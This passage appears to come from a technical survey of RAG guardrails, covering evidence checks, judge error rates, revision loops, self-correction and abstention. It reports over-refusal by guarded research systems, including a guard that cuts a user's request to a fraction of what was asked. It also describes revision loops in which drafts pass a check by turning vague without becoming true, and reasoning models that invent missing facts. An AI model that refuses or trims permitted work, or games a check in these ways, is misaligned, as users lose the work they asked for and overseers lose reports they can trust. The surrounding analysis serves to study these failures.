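$$p = \sigma(0.653 + 0.533S - 0.544G - 0.478U + 0.085R + 0.063N - 0.004K), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *S* is support, *G* is the gap in the evidence, *U* is uncertainty, *R* is relevance, *N* is novelty and *K* is the share of the budget spent. Conflict has no weight because the training questions contained almost none, so only the separate conflict rule can detect it.

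All the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so with these coefficients the score can only range from about 0.41 to about 0.79. The lowest score occurs when the evidence has no support, everything is missing and uncertainty is complete. The threshold is therefore in the lower quarter of this range, and about two-thirds of the states that Pu examined passed it.

A score above 0.50 also doesn't mean that the passages support the answer. The model may know the answer from its training, and its instructions tell it to give its best guess when the documents don't contain one. In an example from Pu, the question asks which English group included the drummer signed by the record label Private Music. The first search returns one useful passage, which names Ringo Starr, and answerability is 0.49. The system removes four irrelevant passages and searches again. The three new passages don't mention Starr or the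 Beatles, but the model's estimate of the gap falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and answerability rises to 0.53. The system answers "The Beatles".

The answer is correct, but a claim check would have to label it insufficient because no retrieved passage connects Starr with the Beatles. A service that promises answers from its own documents would need to run such a check after BeliefRAG decides to answer.

### Why low confidence does not lead straight to abstention

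BeliefRAG abstains only if the evidence is inadequate and another search is unlikely to help. Before the first search, the system has no evidence and is as uncertain as it can be, but Pu's default estimate is that searching has a 59% chance of making the question answerable, so abstaining then could miss an answer. After one search, the default estimate for another is about 7%. This is below the 10% minimum, so the system would stop or abstain unless a correction calls for new passages.

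Uncertainty can also lead to STOP, which still produces an answer. This is reasonable in a quiz but less so at a tax helpline, where a developer might prefer the agent to abstain whenever it is uncertain.

### BeliefRAG's results

Pu compared nine methods on 100 questions from each of six question sets. All nine methods used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the same search tool. In this test, F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes, is a rough measure of cost.

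| Method | Mean F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.407 | 100 |
| Search once | 0.514 | 2,820 |
| Choose the amount of searching once, in advance (Adaptive-RAG) | 0.538 | 3,590 |
| Replace poor evidence (CRAG) | 0.553 | 4,970 |
| Search a fixed number of times | 0.555 | 6,350 |
| BeliefRAG | 0.572 | 3,890 |

BeliefRAG used 39% fewer tokens than fixed repeated search, but its gain in quality is much less certain. Fixed repeated search did slightly better on exact matches (47.7% against 46.5%) and when a model judged whether the answers were correct (65.7% against 63.7%). On one set of trivia questions, answering from memory beat every method that searched. Pu also built simplified versions of several competing methods in the same software, so their scores may not match those of the originals. With a second model, Qwen3-32B, BeliefRAG's F1 advantage was larger,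 at 0.552 against 0.523.

These results don't show whether BeliefRAG abstains at the right times. The tests score an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a system gains nothing by withholding a wrong answer.

### What an exact quotation proves

Requiring a quotation for each verdict might make the judge more reliable. PRIME, a system for checking records against an organisation's requirements, provides a test of this. Before it examines a record, PRIME fixes which combinations of checks justify each conclusion. A separate program, the runtime, logs every result and rejects any conclusion that lacks a complete combination.

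In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) report that an agent that could read the requirements but didn't have to obey them reached unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of 480 tasks, while PRIME reached none. PRIME's result follows from its design, because every check was done in code and the scoring used the same requirements as the runtime.

On another 240 tasks, a language model had to read some of the evidence and judge it, for example to decide whether a clinical-trial registration restricted enrolment to adults. The runtime accepted a judgement only if the agent had read the text and quoted at least eight characters of it word for word. It rejected 72 of 370 judgements because the quotation was not exact.

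Of the 298 judgements it let through, 30 were wrong. Eleven of these errors were about whether a trial enrolled only adults. The model classified six trials with a minimum age below 18 as adults-only, and five with a minimum age of 18 or more as open to minors. Of the 240 tasks, 11 ended in a conclusion that the records did not justify.

The quotation rule stops a model from inventing a passage by confirming that the quoted words appear in the source, but those words may not justify the judgement. For example, a trial registration might read, "Participants must be at least 18 years old, or 16 with a parent's consent." The quotation "18 years" is genuine and exactly eight characters long, but the trial also takes 16-year-olds. Quotations are even less useful for showing that something is absent, because a text that doesn't mention a fixed version, for instance, has no passage saying so.

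Khosravi and Huo then added another check, in which the same model judged the condition again in a fresh call, without its earlier verdict or quotation. The runtime admitted a judgement only if the two calls agreed. Wrong judgements fell to 6 of the 222 admitted, and unjustified conclusions fell from 11 to 2. The added check refused 19 wrong judgements but also 46 correct ones, giving a miss rate of 24% and a false alarm rate of about 18%.

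These rates may partly reflect the answer key, which came from data fields that the agent could not see. In both remaining unjustified conclusions, product names in the text differed from the registry's identifiers. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, dates from 2024, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes.

### How often evidence checks err

Much of the research on evidence checks rests on older models. FActScore (2023) introduced splitting answers into small claims to measure how many were true. In RAGTruth (2024), people marked the unsupported words in answers from six models. MiniCheck (2024) trained small models to check claims against documents, and FaithBench (2025) collected summaries with unsupported content. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the share of RAGTruth's question-answering responses with at least one unsupported passage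 ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. A detector can score well on such data by catching errors that current models rarely make.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares newer judges with a human annotator, who labelled 101 claims from AI search answers, 55 as supported and 46 as unsupported.

| Judge | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 55 (9%) | 0 of 46 |
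| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 55 (9%) | 1 of 46 (2%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 of 55 (5%) | 7 of 46 (15%) |

These rates do not carry over to live use, because the sample contained roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini had accepted and flagged. If Gemini flagged only one claim in ten on live traffic, and the same share of its flags was wrong as in the sample, its false alarm rate would be about 1%. But the 50 accepted claims in the sample are too few to rule out errors in up to about 6% of accepted claims. If 6% of accepted claims were unsupported in this example, Gemini would miss more than a third of all unsupported claims.

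The rates also depend on who labels the claims. On a separate sample labeled by another annotator, GPT-5.2's agreement fell from 94.1% to 82.4%. It flagged 12 claims that this annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

Sanayei and colleagues tested their checker on 100 tasks done by a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8. People had already graded the work against 2,586 criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the checker missed 3% of the failures, and its published precision implies a false alarm rate of just under 3%. This is the best result here on the work of a recent model, but it comes from the checker's developers, and the checker grades finished work. It cost about $3 per task, which is too expensive for checking every answer in most chat assistants.

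Cost also limited the choice of judge in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026). Claude Opus 5's labels matched human labels most closely, but the model was too expensive to run on the full data.

The cardiology study shows that using a cheaper model to check answers can affect the results. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers, GPT-4.1-mini checked them, and Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini flagged as contradicting the guidelines.

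| What the review found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| Genuine error in the answer | 284 |
| Mistake by the checker | 235 |
| Difference between sources | 50 |
| Difference between versions of a guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the flags were genuine errors, so counting every flag as an error would have given about twice the number the checker actually caught. A single run caught only 35.6% to 41.2% of the genuine errors, though three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

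Masimov and colleagues also report a "miss rate" of 3.2%, which looks inconsistent with this because they define the term differently. Their figure is the share of accepted claims that were wrong, whereas this report uses "miss rate" for the share of wrong claims that the check accepted. If 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong and the check flags 40 claims, 20 of them correctly, it misses 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%. Yet only about 3% of the 960 claims it accepts are wrong. That low percentage mostly reflects how accurate the answers were before the check.

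### Why detector scores vary

Detectors do far better on errors that researchers have planted than on errors that models make naturally. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.996 on planted errors. The same method scored 0.67 and 0.66 on two sets of natural errors. This gap is a reason not to rely solely on the result from Sanayei and colleagues, whose checker caught 97% of planted faults and flagged 2% of clean controls.

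Checks can also be less accurate when the source is long. Chen and colleagues built a test with sources of up to 94,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, missed 18% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flagged roughly 29% of the supported ones. Its F1 was about 0.72 on sources with fewer than 5,000 characters and 0.62 on longer ones. Individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so each answer needed several annotators.

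The judge's instructions can affect both error rates. In the legal-citation study, a prompt that directed models to the cited page helped them catch more bad citations, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increases, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest.

Some apparent false alarms are mistakes in the answer key. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests whether judges notice a false claim that researchers have tried to induce in an answer. People reviewed 25 cases in which the answer avoided that claim but the judge still flagged the answer, and they found no false alarms. Most of the answers contained some other error. One credited a lease-accounting rule to the US financial regulator instead of the body that sets accounting standards.

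### Twenty claims in one answer

False alarms add up across the claims in an answer just as they do across several checks. If the check wrongly flags each supported claim with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one claim in a fully supported answer of *n* claims is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a checker wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, and its errors are independent, about 46% of fully correct answers with 20 claims would fail a rule that requires every claim to pass (1 − 0.97²⁰).

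| False alarm rate per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 9% | 38% | 61% | 85% |

To flag no more than 5% of correct 20-claim answers, the check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per claim, far below any rate reported above. This assumes that errors are independent, which they probably are not. A confusing source may cause several false alarms in the same answer, so the same number of false alarms would affect fewer answers. If all the errors clustered this way, the share of correct answers flagged would approach 3%.

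Developers can reduce the damage from false alarms without a better judge. If the system revises only the flagged sentence, a false alarm affects only that sentence. The system can also require a second check to confirm each flag before acting on it. Two independent checks, each with a 3% false alarm rate, would both flag a given supported claim 0.09% of the time, so they would flag only about 2% of correct 20-claim answers. But the system would then miss an unsupported claim if either check missed it. If each check misses 10% of unsupported claims, the pair misses 19%. The real reduction in false alarms would also be smaller, because two models that read the same misleading passage tend to make the same mistake.

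### What the sources cannot settle

An evidence check treats its sources as correct, a limit that *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) adopts openly.

An outdated source can reverse a checker's verdicts. Masimov and colleagues chose recent cardiology guidelines because a model's training may reflect an earlier edition. With the current edition, the checker can catch a threshold that the model has taken from the old one. If a hospital had forgotten to replace the old edition, the same checker would approve the outdated threshold and flag the current one. The checker would have applied its source correctly in both cases, so the remedy is to keep the collection up to date.

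A source can also be false from the start. Pu tested BeliefRAG with passages written to support a wrong answer. It gave that answer on 25% of questions, compared with 35% to 41% for the other methods, and gave the true answer on 30%. Irrelevant passages did much less harm. When they made up 80% of the evidence, accuracy fell by three points, to 87%. A false passage is harder to discard because it addresses the question directly, and a checker would label a claim copied from it "supported".

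The check examines only what the draft contains, so it misses omissions, such as an income limit left out of an answer about childcare. To catch them, it would also have to list the conditions in the source that affect the user and look for each one in the draft.

The labels also depend on what the search found. "Insufficient" may mean that no source covers the claim, or that the right page ranked sixth and the system fetched only five. If the kettle's guarantee is on the manufacturer's page, removing the sentence about it would withhold true and useful information.

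A "supported" label can be wrong for the same reason. The returns page allows 30 days, but another page might exclude clearance items, and the customer's kettle might be one. The judge would find an exact match for "30 days" and would likely stop there. Searching for exceptions to each claim as well as support would make this error less likely, but would require roughly twice as many searches.

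## Sending a draft back for revision: a report pipeline and the experiments on self-correction

When an evidence check flags one sentence of a good answer, blocking the whole answer wastes the rest. More is wasted when the draft is longer. A research report can run to many pages and take minutes to produce, so it shouldn't be discarded over one leaked phone number. Revision can keep the good parts, but it helps only if the new draft is better than the old one.

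### A pipeline that edits its own reports

A deep research system takes a question, plans a series of searches, reads the pages it finds and writes a report with references. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* adds a guard, DeepResearchGuard, that checks the question, the plan, the references and the draft report. To check the draft report, a language model puts it into exactly one of ten categories, and the category determines the severity and the decision.

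| Severity | Categories | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Crime or malicious intent, sexual content, hate, misinformation | Block the report |
| 2 | Privacy violation, excessive length or computation, profanity | Revise it heavily |
| 1 | Format errors, low quality | Make light edits |
| None | Safe | Approve it unchanged |

Suppose a report on a local charity includes a trustee's home address. The model labels it a privacy violation, and a second call receives the report, the label and a short message about the problem. This call instructs the model to fix the problem and keep the report accurate. It doesn't include the web pages behind the report, so the model cannot compare a reworded sentence with its source. It also includes only one label, so if the report has a broken table as well, the model gets no instruction to repair it. The developers noticed that some of their test questions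 had several faults and plan to allow several labels.

The pipeline handles false claims more strictly than private data, since misinformation blocks the whole report. The developers also list "borderline misinformation" among the problems that revision can fix, but they don't explain what counts as borderline.

The output stage doesn't appear to classify a revised report again before release. It scores the report for safety, but the score doesn't seem to stop a bad revision. Earlier, if the model's confidence in its label falls below a threshold, the system asks the user to accept the label, change it or rewrite the text. The developers chose thresholds that they expected to trigger this request about 10% of the time, but in testing about 21% of the data triggered it. Users took 57 seconds on average to decide about a report.

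Revising a request at the input stage can remove most of what the user asked for. In one example, a user asked for a 50,000-word document with at least 2,000 examples and 500 citations. The guard rewrote the request to ask for about 3,000 words, with 10 to 15 examples and 10 to 15 sources. This saves a lot of computation, but the user gets a very different document.

### What the evaluation counted

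The developers tested the whole pipeline on 828 research questions, 200 of them safe. The other 628 included requests for hateful or criminal content, and 208 questions that were merely oversized, badly formatted or full of typos. Five models did the research with and without the guard, which used OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Model doing the research | Defence success, without → with guard | Over-refusal, without → with guard |
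|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.65% → 53.98% | 3.98% → 6.02% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.37% → 60.96% | 13.49% → 6.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.66% → 58.07% | 15.18% → 6.63% |
| o4-mini | 32.41% → 53.73% | 13.73% → 6.51% |
| GPT-5 | 47.34% → 57.36% | 15.70% → 6.16% |

Defence success rose by 16.5 points on average, and over-refusal fell for every model except GPT-4o. But the definition of defence success favours the guard. An unguarded model succeeds only by refusing a risky question, while a guarded system can also succeed by revising it. So an unguarded model that ignores the typing errors in a harmless question and answers it well counts as a failure. Some of the gain must come from this difference, though the results don't show how much.

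The over-refusal rates are also hard to interpret. The developers define them as shares of the 200 benign questions, but 3.98% of 200 is not a whole number. The published rates match whole numbers of cases out of about 830, roughly the size of the entire benchmark. If that was the denominator, the guarded systems wrongly refused 50 to 56 questions, which could be a quarter or more of the benign ones. The defence success rate would also rise, to between 71% and 81% of the risky questions.

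Most of the improvement came from guards that run before the report is written. With o4-mini doing the research, the input guard alone raised defence success from 32.41% to 45.06%. Adding the plan and reference guards raised it to 50.12%, and the output guard added the last 3.6 points.

To test the output guard separately, the developers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 100 draft reports so that each fell into a bad category. Half of these cases also had a corrupted plan. Depending on the model doing the research, the guard missed between 41% and 61% of the bad drafts and flagged at most 6% of acceptable ones. The developers told GPT-4o-mini to spread the fault through the whole document, so an isolated fault, such as a single private address in a long report, would probably be harder to find.

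A language model also scored the reports from 1 to 5 on coherence, credibility, safety, depth and breadth. The four guards together raised o4-mini's average by 0.61 points, or about 15%. The credibility score covers the authority of the sources and the quality of the citations. None of the five scores directly measures whether the report's statements are true, so the result doesn't show that revision made the reports more accurate. The guard also added between 4.8 and 7.3 minutes to a task that had taken two or three minutes, which matters less for a long report than for a chat reply.

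### Retries and what happens when they run out

DeepResearchGuard revises a draft only once. A full revision loop also checks the revised draft and sends it back with new feedback if it fails. The loop ends when a draft passes or the system reaches its retry limit. *interwhen*, the Microsoft system with formally proved checking code, allows five retries and then returns "No solution".

A system could also fall back on an earlier draft. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats revision as a control problem, like keeping a room at a steady temperature. One part judges whether the drafts have settled and can roll back a change. The design also includes measures of how often corrections overshoot or swing back and forth, two problems that a loop has no protection against if it returns its latest draft by default.

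### When a model reviews its own answer

The simplest feedback is a request to check the answer again. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback and that trying could make the answers worse. Some earlier successes had relied on an answer key, which an output guardrail does not have, to tell the model which answers were wrong.

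Newer models do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer questions, then review and revise their answers without outside help. One test, SAT, asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Such values are hard to find, but anyone can check them by putting them into the formula. The other two tests below use multiple-choice questions from a set of difficult reasoning puzzles (BBEH) and an expert-level exam (HLE). Each cell gives the percentage of all questions on which a wrong answer became right, then the percentage on which a right answer became wrong.

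| Model | SAT | BBEH | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT and BBEH, 2.5 for HLE) | 3.0 / 0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On SAT, review fixed many wrong answers and made almost no right ones wrong. On the BBEH puzzles, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more answers wrong than they fixed. All five models gained on HLE, but Haiku had answered only 11% of those questions correctly at first, and it then changed about three-quarters of those right answers to wrong ones. Many of the right answers were probably guesses, and if so, its revisions were mostly new guesses rather than corrections.

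Stav and colleagues also had two models rate how easy it is to verify answers to each type of BBEH puzzle. Review tended to help more on the types rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65), but it did little or made things worse on tasks such as recommending a film. In the word game Codenames, Haiku's score fell when it reviewed its clues, and it changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, so it wasn't telling good clues from bad ones.

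### Why the starting accuracy matters

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) separates the two effects of review into a correction rate *c*, the share of wrong answers that become right, and a corruption rate *γ*, the share of right answers that become wrong. If a share *A* of the answers was right before review, the share afterwards is

$$A' = A(1-\gamma) + (1-A)\,c.$$

On the BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro corrected 25% of its wrong answers and spoiled 3.5% of its right ones, so review raised its accuracy by about one point from 84%. If the online shop's assistant had the same two rates but 95% of its drafts were right before review, its accuracy would fall to about 93%, because it would have so many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. With DeepSeek's rates (11.5% corrected and 8.3% spoiled), it would fall to about 88%.

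Review leaves accuracy unchanged when

$$A = \frac{c}{c+\gamma},$$

which is about 88% for Gemini 3 Pro's rates and 58% for DeepSeek's. Below that level review helps, and above it review does harm. Repeating the review doesn't get around the limit. If the rates stay the same, each round moves accuracy closer to the break-even level, from whichever side it started. Real rates will vary, since right answers to easy questions should be harder to dislodge, so these figures illustrate the problem and don't predict the shop's results.

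A separate check can protect most of the good answers by sending back only the drafts it flags. Suppose the check has the shop's earlier error rates (4% false alarms and 10% misses) and the revising model has Gemini 3 Pro's rates. Then only 4% of the correct drafts risk a harmful revision, and accuracy rises from 95% to about 96%. With DeepSeek's rates, accuracy would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. The size of the gain depends on whether the model can fix the errors the check finds.

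### Newer models, and reviewing in a fresh session

Some of the newest models still make new errors when they review their work. *SIRIS* (2026) tests how well models judge whether a research recommendation still holds despite an error in the simulator behind it. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its choices, it corrected 31 and introduced 10 new errors, which raised its judgement score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a gain of one point. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by restoring good recommendations they had first abandoned, so review can also correct excessive doubt.

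A model may also find it harder to spot mistakes in its own answer than in someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* cites work by Tsui (2026) on 14 open non-reasoning models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. The average "blind spot rate" was 64.5%. *Cross-Context Review* proposes reviewing the draft in a new session, where the model would read it as someone else's work. That is easy to try, but a new session gives the model no new facts about the kettle's guarantee.

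Finding an error and repairing it can also be separate abilities. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors, compared with 82% for GPT-3.5, yet both corrected errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. A revision loop that started only when that Claude model reported an error would rarely have run. The models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The suggested explanation, that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, could still apply.

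### Feedback from outside the model

Code that tests an answer can supply information the model lacks. In *interwhen*, a copy of the running model periodically extracts facts from the unfinished reasoning, such as the moves made so far in a maze, and code checks them against the rules. If the code finds a violation, the system discards what the model has written since that point and continues with the feedback added. The model keeps writing during each check, so checking adds almost no time when the reasoning is correct.

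On SpatialMap, a set of questions about the positions of places on a map, the developers compared several ways of checking Qwen3-30B's answers.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No revision | 74.7% |
| A critic model reviews each finished answer | 73.9% |
| Code checks each finished answer, up to four attempts | 74.8% |
| Code checks the reasoning as it develops | 84.7% |
| The same, up to four attempts | 85.3% |

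The critic didn't help, which fits the results on self-review. But code didn't help much either when it checked only finished answers, so outside feedback alone cannot explain the ten-point gain. Timing also seems to matter, perhaps because a model has trouble abandoning a long argument it has already built on an early mistake. On the maze test, the score was 88.8% when code checked finished answers and 97.9% when code checked the reasoning, with four attempts each.

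Most of the gain on the maze test came from the first piece of feedback, which raised the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 88%. This supports a small retry limit, at least where the feedback is precise. Feedback such as "You cannot move left from this square" identifies exactly what to change, unlike a vague comment such as "This answer may be misleading."

Feedback can introduce errors when a check raises a false alarm. *interwhen* proves that feedback never lowers the chance of ending in a correct state if three conditions hold. First, correct reasoning must be more likely to stay correct than wrong reasoning is to recover without feedback. Second, feedback on a real error must fix it at least as often as the model would on its own. Third, the check must either raise no false alarms or give feedback that makes correct reasoning no less likely to stay correct. If the check does raise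 false alarms, the third condition is hard to guarantee for a model that tends to abandon its answer when challenged.

### Keeping the old draft as a candidate

A system doesn't have to accept a revision just because it is newer. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, propose a method that makes the revised draft compete with the original. The model first writes several answers to a problem, three for reasoning questions and five for code. It then judges each answer against a list of requirements as satisfied, violated or unknown. The software converts these judgements into a score between 0 and 1 for each requirement and multiplies the scores:

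$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gets about 0.41. If no answer reaches 0.5, or if at least three judgements on necessary requirements are unresolved, the model writes three more answers: a repair of the best one, a repair of the second best, and a new one that takes another approach. New programs must compile and pass the public tests. The remaining new answers are then compared with the original best answer under the same requirements.

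Tomihari and Ichikawa compared their method with one that only selects among the first answers, using two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on eight sets of problems. Their method did better in nine of the 16 combinations of model and problem set, the same in four and worse in three. The largest gain was four points, for Qwen on a set of graduate-level science questions. Most differences were around a point or less, and they note that the runs don't establish statistical significance.

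On 1,055 programming problems, repair solved some that selecting among the first five answers could not, because all five were wrong. This was the case for Gemma on 117 problems, and repair produced and selected a correct program for 18 of them. For Qwen, it did so for 7 of 215. But with repair, Gemma also ended with a wrong answer on 18 problems for which at least one of its first five programs was correct. Selection alone made 14 such errors. The two methods rank answers differently, so repair may not have caused the extra four.

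Keeping the original winner lets the system reject a bad revision, but doesn't guarantee that it will. On one problem, all five of Qwen's first programs were correct and the system still returned a wrong one. The same model writes, judges and repairs the answers, so the mistake that led it to make a bad repair may also lead it to judge that repair better. Checking and repair took 109 seconds per programming problem for Gemma and 69 for Qwen, which is too long for most chat assistants.

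### Passing the check without becoming true

A revision loop selects for drafts that pass the check, including bad drafts that the check misses. Suppose the kettle draft promises a two-year guarantee and the check finds no support for it. The model might fix this by removing the claim, or it might write "The kettle comes with the usual guarantee", which is also unsupported but vague enough for the check to miss.

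The risk grows with each retry. Suppose the model cannot answer a question correctly, and the check misses a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that a wrong answer gets through in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-0.10)^k.$$

The chance of releasing a wrong answer is 10% with no retries, 19% with one and about 47% with five. Out of 500 such questions, the system would release about 50 wrong answers without retries and about 234 with five. A check that catches the same mistake every time would release fewer. One that gives detailed feedback could release more, because the feedback also reveals which words to avoid.

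No one appears to have published a good count of drafts that failed a check, passed after rewriting and were still wrong. Developers sometimes report the rise in the pass rate instead, as An and colleagues did for AWS's check. The rate could rise because the answers are better or because they suit the check better, and distinguishing the two requires an independent assessment.

The closest evidence comes from incomplete checks. In a simulated telecoms service, *interwhen* used code written from the company's policy to correct an agent's actions. The policy allowed data top-ups of at most 2 GB, but the task required exactly 2 GB, so an agent that added 1 GB would have passed the check without completing the task. Qwen3-30B completed 32% of the tasks without checks and 42% with checks based on the policy alone. Adding rules that the developers had learned from recorded failures raised this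 to 71%, and also checking that the agent had taken every requested step raised it to 88%. Better checks clearly helped, although rules learned from failures on a benchmark may suit that benchmark unusually well.

Programming tests offer a cleaner way to measure the problem, because researchers can hide some of them. Tomihari and Ichikawa let their system see only the public tests while it revised a program, then used the full set to decide whether the program was correct. They also instructed the model to treat each reported fault as a possibility and ignore unsupported criticism during repair, but didn't test the effect of that instruction separately. Prose answers have no hidden tests, but an assistant's operator could have people review a random sample of the drafts that passed only after revision and compare their error rate with that of drafts that passed the first time.

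## Asking the user: experiments on when a model should clarify

Rewriting a draft cannot supply a fact that only the user knows, such as which of their two kettles has broken. The system has to ask, but each question takes the user's time, and some questions cannot help.

### Several readings, a missing fact, or no answer anywhere

An evidence check may report "insufficient support" in three situations that need different decisions.

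| Situation | Example | What would settle it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question has several readings | "Can I still return my kettle?", from someone who bought two | Which kettle she means | Clarify |
| A fact about the user is missing | "What will return postage cost me?", when the price depends on the region | Where she lives | Clarify, or verify if her order record has the address |
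| No source has the answer | "Will you still sell this kettle in five years?" | Nothing that she or the shop can supply | Block, with a message that nobody knows |

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) separates ambiguity from a missing fact by the stage at which the problem arises. Ambiguity arises first, when the model works out what the question means, because the question has several meanings, each with its own answer. If a fact is missing, the question has one clear meaning, but the model then has too little information to work out the answer.

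Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, add that a question is unanswerable if no further detail from the user would make it answerable. Their example of a question that only lacks a fact comes from an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The question could be answered once the weight was known, so a refusal would be a poor response.

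### QuestBench: removing one fact from a problem

Li and colleagues built problems in which exactly one more fact is enough for a solution. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many she has now. As an equation,

$$y = x_0 - x_1, \qquad x_1 = 1.$$

The model cannot find *y* without *x*₀, the number of eggs Janet started with. It chooses from a list whether to ask for *x*₀, ask for *x*₁, or say that no question is needed. The right choice is to ask for *x*₀, because the problem already gives *x*₁.

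For the real maths problems, annotators translated school exercises into variables and equations, and software confirmed that the equations gave the right answer. The team then removed one necessary value, along with any irrelevant ones. In the logic problems, the model is given rules about a person called Alice and has to work out whether she has some property. In the planning problems, it has to find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing exactly how they start out. In some of these, the shortest solution is the same wherever the hidden block is, so the right choice is "No questions needed".

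The table gives the share of problems on which each model chose a right option, without worked examples in its instructions.

| Method | Logic | Planning | Maths, as equations | Maths, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
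| Ordinary search program, 10 steps deep | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

The maths problems are easier partly because they are small, averaging 3.5 variables, compared with about 38 in the logic problems and 46 in the planning problems. Weak reasoning doesn't explain all of the low scores. When Li and colleagues kept only the logic problems that a model could solve once given the missing fact, its score for choosing which question to ask hardly changed.

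The models also rarely signaled uncertainty. In another test, they could answer "not sure" to planning problems, and this was the right answer to 41.8% of them. GPT-4o gave that answer 0.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6%. A guardrail that asked the user for clarification only when the model answered "not sure" would therefore almost never have asked.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the logic and planning scores are probably out of date. The search program's results should last longer. When the rules are already written formally, code can find the missing fact more reliably than these models could. Similarly, when Amazon's solver returns a SATISFIABLE result, the two scenarios it provides can expose a missing condition.

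### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. They counted a response as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for example by asking for details, adding a caveat or admitting ignorance. The scores therefore measure whether a model abstained, but not whether it chose correctly between asking a question and refusing.

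Models were best at abstaining on questions whose answers nobody knows, with nearly perfect scores on one such dataset. They were worst on a medical dataset with missing patient details, where they hardly ever abstained even though asking the user would have helped.

Training a model to reason at length made this worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems but left abstention unchanged or reduced it. The researchers suspect that training which rewards definite correct answers teaches models to give a definite answer to everything.

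The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap between reasoning models' internal signals about a problem and their answers to the user. A guardrail could search the reasoning for doubts, but this would raise more false alarms because some models habitually write "Wait" and express doubt on problems they can solve. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model with little increase in false alarms.

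### Newer models: abstaining too rarely or too often

The finding that models seldom abstain no longer holds for all models. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about satellite images. It includes answerable recognition questions and 12 questions with insufficient evidence, which each model attempted three times.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions |
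|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 of 36 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |

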